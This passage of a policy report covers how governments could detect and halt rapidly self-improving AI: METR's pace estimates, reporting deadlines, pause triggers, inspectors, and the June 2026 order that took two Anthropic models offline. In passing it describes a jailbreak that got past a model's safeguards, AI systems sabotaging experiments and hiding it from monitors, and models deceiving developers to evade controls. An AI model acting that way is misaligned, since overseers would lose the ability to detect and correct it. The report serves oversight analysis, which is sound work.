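The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps. If every step takes three months, only four fit in a year, and capability stays finite however large each step is. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per step shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Infinitely many steps fit within 2 years if they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but not within any finite time if they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because the total grows without limit.

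Chan and colleagues' projection ends with a two-week doubling, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last for months. Developers would have to get the later doublings mostly from quicker methods, such as further training of an existing model, or learn to train new models much faster. No one knows how far either approach can go. Ord notes that some improvement loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the software around it, but he expects such gains to run out soon if the model itself does not change.

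He thinks it quite plausible that progress will first continue at the pace human researchers set, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches a minimum, capability would grow at a steady but much higher percentage rate. Finally, capability would level off, perhaps because of the kind of chip or algorithm or the available data, and possibly well below the highest intelligence that is physically achievable.

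Governments have little reason to care whether the curve would ever reach infinity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

Ord's results on measurement matter more for regulation. Nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether an explosion will follow, because that depends on how the process behaves later. Near the borderline between explosive and non-explosive growth, a tiny difference in returns leads to very different outcomes, and the available measurements of AI ability are rough. A regulator who waits for proof that an explosion has begun may therefore not get it until the explosion is nearly over. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence.

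### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the actual pace is still METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement has roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the method. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

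The estimate that includes models from all developers is lower, at 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's scores before October 2025 understated how good its models were, which made the later rise look steeper than it was. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to its early part, in late 2025.

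A doubling is compatible with almost any forecast. AI assistance may have given Anthropic one large boost that will not recur, or the company's progress may keep accelerating. One year of scores is not enough to tell which. The growth model does not help much either, because it assumes full automation and people still do much of the work. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the view that limited compute or hard-to-automate tasks will soon stop it.

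The finding also bears on a dispute over how much staff productivity speeds up progress. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this, guessing that a 40-fold acceleration of research labour would do much more than double the pace. Within months, METR was attributing most of an approximate doubling in the pace of progress to AI. Unless productivity had risen sharply in the meantime, Anthropic had probably underestimated how much productivity gains speed up progress.

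### What a delay costs

The progress a government misses while it waits equals the speed-up multiplied by the delay. If AI advances ten times as fast as it does today, a report that arrives three days late arrives after thirty days' worth of progress at today's pace. The table shows this calculation for some real delays.

| Delay | Progress missed at twice today's pace | Progress missed at ten times today's pace |
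|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, New York's limit for reporting a serious safety incident | 6 days | 1 month |
| 15 days, California's limit | 1 month | 5 months |
| 12 weeks, from the start of METR's work at Anthropic to its publication | 5½ months | 2 years 4 months |
| 18 months, the lead-in for most of one draft federal bill | 3 years | 15 years |

The 15 years in the last row would be right only if the pace were already ten times today's when the 18 months begin. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the pace starts at today's level and reaches tenfold only near the end. If the lead-in began on the day of full automation, a government would miss the nine doublings, which equal a little under three and a half years of software progress at today's rate. The law would come into force shortly after the pace had passed ten times today's. The calculation also overstates the effect on AI as a whole,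 because some of today's progress comes from additional chips, and factories would not produce those ten times faster.

Governments could tolerate the shorter delays. An official who learns of an incident three days later, after the technology has made a month's worth of progress, can still respond. The long delays come from studying the problem, passing a law and waiting for it to take effect, which together would take years even at twice today's pace.

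### Triggers fixed in advance

A government can complete the slow steps in advance, as Chan and colleagues urge, and activate its measures as evidence comes in. Stock exchanges already have rules of this kind. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They stop it again at 13%, and at 20% they end trading for the day. Regulators introduced the first version of these rules after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020 the market hit the 7% limit on four days, and each time trading stopped automatically.

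The comparison is limited because a share index is public and updated every few seconds, and the exchange itself runs the computers that would have to stop, whereas an AI developer holds both the measurements and the off switch. Even in financial markets, a badly chosen limit can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed. It closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. An AI developer that saw a limit coming might likewise hurry to finish its next training run.

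Someone also has to choose what to measure. Pachocki, of OpenAI, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki notes several difficulties, including that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and does not reflect advances made after the initial training.

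In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that limiting how well models predict text in pre-training would be good, but that other ways of slowing progress would be better. They add that companies could game the limit, for instance by training an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text poorly, so the limit would not catch it.

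The limit also has to be low enough to leave time to act. According to the figures behind the 17-month projection, the pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation and reaches five times today's pace after 15 months. A trigger set at double today's pace would leave between seven and eight months before the pace reached tenfold, while one set at five times would leave less than two months. If the pace were reported quarterly, the fivefold trigger might not go off until after the pace had reached the tenfold level it was meant to prevent.

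A rule based on the pace already reached has a clear advantage over one that requires a regulator to find that an explosion is under way, because it doesn't depend on a forecast that, by Ord's analysis, nobody can make reliably. It will sometimes stop a company whose progress was about to slow down anyway. That would do real harm, but much less if the halt were short and the conditions for lifting it were clear.

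A standing requirement for approval applies without anyone having to trigger it. In Luuk's simulation of fast digital work, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 possible improvements required slow outside approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. The more intelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval made up a much larger share of its total time. For the same reason, requiring approval before each new model joined the research would slow an automated laboratory proportionally more than one run by people.

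Most of these tools do not exist yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to the statement, the world lacked the technical and governance tools to do this. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who signed it, wanted the tools built before they were needed.

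### How much time a halt buys

Even a halt that starts on time may achieve little if it covers only part of the work. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

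Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, expect the delay to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median postponement of two to three days in the group's model, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

The six-week delay amounts to three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) confirms that the delay covers only the pretraining of one model. In the meantime, people and agents can keep using existing models to look for better methods, and the company can apply whatever they find when the training run begins. The new model should therefore turn out better than it would have if training had started in November. Anthropic can also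 use the chips intended for pretraining for other research, much as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

A delay has more effect if it is repeated. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Such a wait in effect sets a minimum for part of Ord's generation time. Lifland estimates that the longer period, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

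In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn, but far shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, far more than either waiting period would add on these figures.

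All these forecasts come from one model with wide uncertainty, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also measure only the time until certain capabilities appear. Anthropic moved technical staff into safeguards work during its six-week delay, and if their work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have had a benefit beyond the three days.

Faster AI research would leave a slow government further behind, but it would also make each day of a complete halt to research more valuable. At ten times today's pace, a six-week halt would delay more than a year's worth of progress at today's rate. To get that benefit, a government would have to stop the agents and the experiments as well as the big training run, at every developer close to the frontier.

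## Whether outsiders could see it happening

A rule that takes effect at a certain pace of progress works only if someone outside the company knows the actual pace. But lawmakers designed most existing reporting rules for products that companies sell, and an intelligence explosion would probably start in systems that no customer had used.

### Why it would start out of sight

A developer can use a new model for research as soon as its training ends. The public gets the model later, after safety tests and product work, and only if the company has enough chips to serve customers. If a model were unusually good at research, its developer would have a strong reason to withhold it, as many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected.

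The system that does the research may also differ a lot from anything the company sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes several differences. Staff often use versions that do not refuse requests, because refusals get in the way of research. A company can let an internal system read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which it would not let a customer's chatbot do. Customers like a product to stay the same, so developers release fixed versions that outsiders can test. Internally, engineers can retrain a model every day and split it into several variants without announcing anything.

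Outsiders can still test released models, but the results will be out of date if the company is already using a better model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. One reason is that a test stops being informative once models get almost everything right. Chan and colleagues noted in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

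### What an outsider would need to measure

In the same March paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies could track. Several concern the share of research that AI does, which is hard to measure precisely. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August, for example, depends on what the company counts as leading a piece of work.

One alternative is to track how researchers spend their days, using software that sorts their screen activity. If people who used to write code and run experiments now mostly write instructions for AI and read its output, AI has taken over much of their old job. Staff surveys are cheaper, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. A company could also list the actions its AI systems may take without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. But the list would describe official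 policy, and in practice staff may routinely approve the other actions without checking them.

Efficiency gains are the most direct sign of faster progress. To measure them, a company works out how much compute it needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If it needs half as much as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. In the 17-month projection, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the fifth takes about 1.5. A regulator who saw the doubling time fall that far would have strong evidence of an acceleration, whatever the cause. But a company might keep reducing the compute it needs to score 50% on a test without ever scoring above 75%. Some apparent software gains also come from larger training runs, because certain methods work better at scale.

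A developer divides its compute among training, experiments, agents for its own staff and services for customers. If the internal agents' portion grows much faster than the customers' portion, the company is probably automating its research, since ordinary commercial growth would mostly increase the second. Accountants can produce a simpler figure from records they already keep:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending

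A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its compute spending without changing its staff or other spending, the share rises to 90%. One very large training run or more expensive chips could also raise the share. Chan and colleagues add in their later paper on intelligence explosions that separating compute for experiments from compute for agents would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. Companies guard these numbers, and many stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

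An outsider would also want to know how much of the work people still check. AI agents produce more code and experiments every month, so if staff keep reviewing the same amount, the share they review will fall. Companies could record how many faults are later found in AI-written work, sorted by how carefully someone had reviewed it. They could also instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment under controlled conditions, and count how often their monitoring detects it. Real sabotage attempts are worth counting too, though a falling count might only mean the systems had become better at hiding them.

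Most of these measures track automation that has already happened, and they can miss a sudden acceleration in progress. Suppose AI does all of the research except choosing which projects to pursue, which people do slowly. The automation figures will be very high, but progress will be only moderately fast. Once AI learns to choose projects too, progress may jump even though the figures barely change.

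Nobody has settled what level of automation should cause alarm. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report figures on automation, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. And because companies collect the data themselves, a company that feared government intervention could understate its progress.

### What the law makes visible

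The main rules are two American state laws and the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act.

| Rule | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | What officials receive about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
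| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, but limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Similar summaries, plus a registration that companies renew every two years |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A general description of the company's safety process, with detailed reports for models on the market |

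The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but an intelligence explosion might not count as an incident. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a company's research suddenly ran ten times faster, but nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one, the company would have nothing to report under this definition.

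A reporting deadline also starts to run only once the company knows what has happened. The first signs of the break-in at Hugging Face appeared in May 2026, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. At least six weeks passed between the first signs and the disclosure, so even a 72-hour deadline might not have brought a report before the second half of July. The public first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, and if the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no outside victim to disclose it.

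Both state laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". It might refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. Until someone defines it, each company can choose the reading that suits it.

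The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company regards each change as minor, it doesn't have to update its summary early. At ten times today's pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen in the three months between summaries. Officials also get the company's summary without the test results behind it, and neither law gives them a way to check it. Chan and colleagues observe that the existing rules either cover internal research poorly or do not say which indicators to report. A developer could probably comply with California's law without disclosing how much of its research AI does.

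European law looks stronger, at least as written. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper think its research exemption is too narrow to cover a company that uses AI to build commercial models. The Act's code of practice calls for reassessment when a model gains new tools or much more computing power to run on, although the developer decides which changes are big enough. But the Act covers internal systems only if they are used within the EU. An American company that kept its research agents in California could argue that the EU had no right to be told about them, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

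Illinois has tried to address the lack of checking with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. That may be too slow for AI, even if it would be reasonable for most industries, because Claude took the lead in a quarter of Anthropic's research within five months.

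The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Its main penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which would not deter a company that plans to use the model only internally. Kwon and Casper add that officials must already know whom to ask, and that they would have no reason to ask about a purely internal system. Knowing whom to ask is less of a problem with today's frontier developers, which are well known, than with a new company or a known one that has a project nobody suspects.

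### What companies choose to disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on research automation that none of these laws specifically requires. OpenAI has reported that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold over five months. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites this rise as a sign that companies are well on the way to recursive self-improvement. Such figures are useful, but each company picks its own measures and warning levels.

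In March, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the point at which AI would compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's "High" level applied to a model that helped every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Nobody can convert one measure into the other, and a company can also revise its threshold, as Anthropic had done by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

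Outsiders sometimes cannot tell what a company's figures mean. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic seemed to say that AI had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research complained that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by this claim or how confident it was in it, and that almost no information about the survey behind it was public. METR (2026) concluded that the risk report Anthropic issued in February did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a document that the public has not seen, containing the survey questions, an internal review and some results of its monitoring for acceleration.

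METR's November assessment of Anthropic went deeper. Its team studied performance data for both released and unreleased models, reviewed figures on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. But according to Lorica, the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It told METR that it had redacted heavily to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

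Those terms were better than the ones for a lighter review a few weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It asked for no redactions. But if a company used such a veto, the public might never learn that a review existed.

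METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled made national news the same day, in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Readers could not check the most important evidence, and METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR, which in turn has to trust that Anthropic showed it the right evidence.

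The public has still learned more about automated research from voluntary disclosure than from disclosure required by law. Anthropic also let METR publish its view that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't only seeking good publicity. But a company can stop disclosing voluntarily whenever it wants, and a developer that believed it was about to pull far ahead of its rivals would have more reason than ever to do so.

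### Auditors and resident inspectors

A government could make outside checks less dependent on companies' goodwill by requiring the independent tests or resident supervisors that Chan and colleagues suggest. The requirement would apply mainly to companies whose AI is among the most capable at research, or exceeds a set level of research ability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors can see a power plant's monitoring data as it comes in, so they do not have to wait for an accident or a quarterly summary.

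Anthropic has voluntarily started giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Someone who works alongside the staff can notice things that never reach a report, such as reviewers approving changes they have not read. A legal requirement would extend this access to companies unwilling to grant it.

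Ginns and colleagues would also build inspection into the computers. Under their plan, a research AI could act only through a single gateway, which would record every action and store a copy of the record outside the company. A monitoring model from a different AI developer would check all non-routine work and report to an independent panel. The panel would answer to a government body and could bypass the company's board. It could review the previous day's work, which would be much better than relying on a summary of the previous quarter's. Ginns and colleagues worked through how the design would handle five invented incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in experiments, and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. This was a mild test because they chose both the design and the incidents.

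Cost is the weakest objection to inspectors. A resident team of 20 people at half a million dollars each would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of the revenue of the smallest company that New York's law covers in full, and a far smaller share of a leading developer's revenue. It would be harder to find 20 people who understand frontier research well enough to question it and don't already work for a developer.

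Companies have a better case on trade secrets. A training method can be worth billions of dollars, and publishing it could speed up every rival, including the careless ones. Confidential inspection avoids most of that damage, but each inspector could leak a secret, take it to a new employer or be targeted by foreign spies. Companies would find the plan by Ginns and colleagues even harder to accept, because a competitor's model would be reading their research. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the plan assumes the company is willing or legally compelled. A government could reduce the risk by letting inspectors work only on the company's premises and by combining figures from across the industry before publishing them.

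Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect, or hope to work for them later, a problem called regulatory capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant for this reason. Inspectors may also see a problem and do little about it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, supervised Wells Fargo while the bank's staff opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the agency's own review found that its examiners had known by 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices, and that the agency had not taken timely and effective action.

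The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has a different worry, that nobody yet knows how to do the inspecting. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against agreed standards, but AI companies do not make standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that such standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgement. Heavy redaction therefore does more harm than it first appears to, because other researchers cannot learn from evidence they never see.

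Her objection applies more to judging danger than to measuring speed. An inspector does not need a theory of loss of control to find out how many chips are running research agents, or whether the time it takes to double efficiency has halved. Resident inspectors with access to those records could probably detect a rapid acceleration at a known company, even if they could not agree on what it meant.

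### Secret and foreign projects

Inspectors cannot monitor a project that their government does not know about or has no authority over. But large AI projects use a lot of electricity. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in 2024, need roughly 150 megawatts including cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. A site of that size has power lines or generators and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The research group Epoch AI combines such pictures with building permits to estimate the capacity of the biggest AI data centres.

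Outsiders have caught at least one developer using more power equipment than its permit applications covered. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, released thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

Heat shows that chips are running but not what they are computing. Power use sometimes reveals a big training run, because tens of thousands of chips pause and restart together. Meta's engineers reported sudden swings of tens of megawatts when training Llama 3. A grid operator might recognise that pattern if the company did not smooth it out with batteries.

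Research agents are much harder to spot. They work on separate tasks, like copies of a chatbot serving different customers, so a data centre could switch from serving customers to automated research with little change in its power use. Monitoring built into the chips might reveal the switch, but satellites could not. A secret project inside a known data centre is therefore harder to find than a secret data centre in a remote area.

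Rapid self-improvement might not need a large part of a data centre. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that 1% of OpenAI's output would sustain about 200,000 automated researchers. They would still need chips for experiments, so they might make less progress than their number suggests.

Chip sales records help reveal foreign AI projects, because a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips and know who bought them. But smuggling makes the totals unreliable. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Ten thousand chips would hardly matter, but several hundred thousand could have equipped a frontier developer of the time. Chips made inside a country that wants to hide them may never appear in foreign records.

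Changes in what researchers publish and where they work can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. An analyst today could look for AI researchers who stop publishing, skip conferences or move to the same city, and could estimate a company's headcount from public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. But frontier developers already publish little of their best work, so an analyst could infer less from silence than Flyorov did. Automation would also let a secret project run with fewer people.

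A whistleblower may be the best hope of finding a project hidden inside a known company. California protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but Kwon and Casper note that the protection covers staff responsible for addressing the risk of serious incidents, which could leave out an engineer who noticed where the chips were going. They found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

All of these signs have innocent explanations, and secret projects are presumably rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose the world has 1,000 large data centres and two of them host secret projects. Analysts flag 90% of the secret projects but wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary sites. They would flag about 50 ordinary sites and probably both secret ones, so fewer than one flag in 25 would be right. A second check of the same quality, say on chip purchases, would cut the wrongly flagged sites to two or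 three, but it would raise the chance of missing each secret project from 10% to 19%.

This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most American intelligence agencies believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The analysts already expected to find a nuclear programme, so the attempted purchase seemed to confirm other evidence that was just as weak. Agencies can also miss a very large programme. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning them, and Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

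With AI, a false alarm could push a government into racing or attacking a rival that had done nothing unusual. A missed project could be just as serious, because automated research might go through its fastest stage in a few months, whereas the Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before the defection.

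## Who can order a halt, and what happened in June 2026

Officials who think a company's AI has become dangerous need legal authority to stop it. No American statute gives the federal government a general power to halt an AI system. In June 2026 the government used export controls instead, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline the same day.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The two models had the same underlying abilities. Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

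Anthropic and the government were also already in dispute. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

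At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026), so that evening it switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models running.

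Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

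The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the order followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that people could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. Officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The second concern fits a ban on foreigners better, because Americans could also misuse a jailbroken model.

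On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and to its own foreign staff. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

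### A law written for exports

The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act is the Commerce Department's main authority over products with both civilian and military uses. It lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly used these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

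Export law can apply to someone in a San Francisco office because it treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned deemed exports, which supports Just Security's reading.

The Act is well suited to emergencies because the department can act without a court's permission or public notice. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual law for challenging federal agencies in court, but a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the Act.

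Just Security calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Earlier letters dealt with particular customers, whereas this one excluded all non-Americans. The government never publicly explained what a jailbreak that finds software flaws had to do with weapons of mass destruction, and a judge might have found the connection weak. The controls ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule.

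### How much of the work the order stopped

The case shows that a state can take a public AI model offline within hours if the developer complies. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and obeyed it anyway. The order was also easy to carry out because customers reached both models over the internet and Anthropic could cut them all off at once. If the company had published the weights, users would have kept their copies.

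The order would have done much less to stop self-improvement. Anthropic kept its chips, its older models and the weights of the new ones. By the company's account, the order applied only to foreigners, so American staff could apparently have kept using Fable and Mythos for research. It is not publicly known whether they did.

A ban on access for foreign staff could still slow a company down. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that so many foreigners work on frontier models that applying the same rule to every developer might make it illegal to build them at all. A government could therefore use export law to slow research indirectly, but this would work less well as companies handed more of their research to AI agents, which have no nationality.

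The government acted only three days after the launch, but Fable was a public product that other companies could try and complain about. Amazon could not have warned anyone about a model that Anthropic used only in its own research.

### Asking instead of ordering

The government can also ask a company to stop. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had made such a request some weeks before. According to the summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. It wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

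While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. He also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company agreed.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded publicly in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they had also restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause. They defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and added that "American labs are not the only research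 labs." Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

The companies' actions do not show what happened. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that could break cryptography. He may have been responding to the NSA or may have reached the same conclusion himself. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. If the NSA had asked for a pause by then, either the request did not cover that work or Anthropic had finished it before the request.

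If the reports are right, the request covered research inside the companies, which the June order did not. It was also much narrower, since it affected only one subject. But a company can refuse a request without penalty, and outsiders cannot check whether it has complied. Requests work best when the company already shares the worry, as both companies seem to have done about cryptography. When Amodei reportedly refused to withdraw Fable, the government needed an order, and other companies may now be more likely to agree to its requests.

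VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a "secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. An executive order signed shortly before the Fable dispute set up only a voluntary scheme, in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. VandeHei considers the secret arrangement smart and proactive. It is probably faster than a public process, but outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally or rejects models for good reasons.

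### Emergency powers in America and Europe

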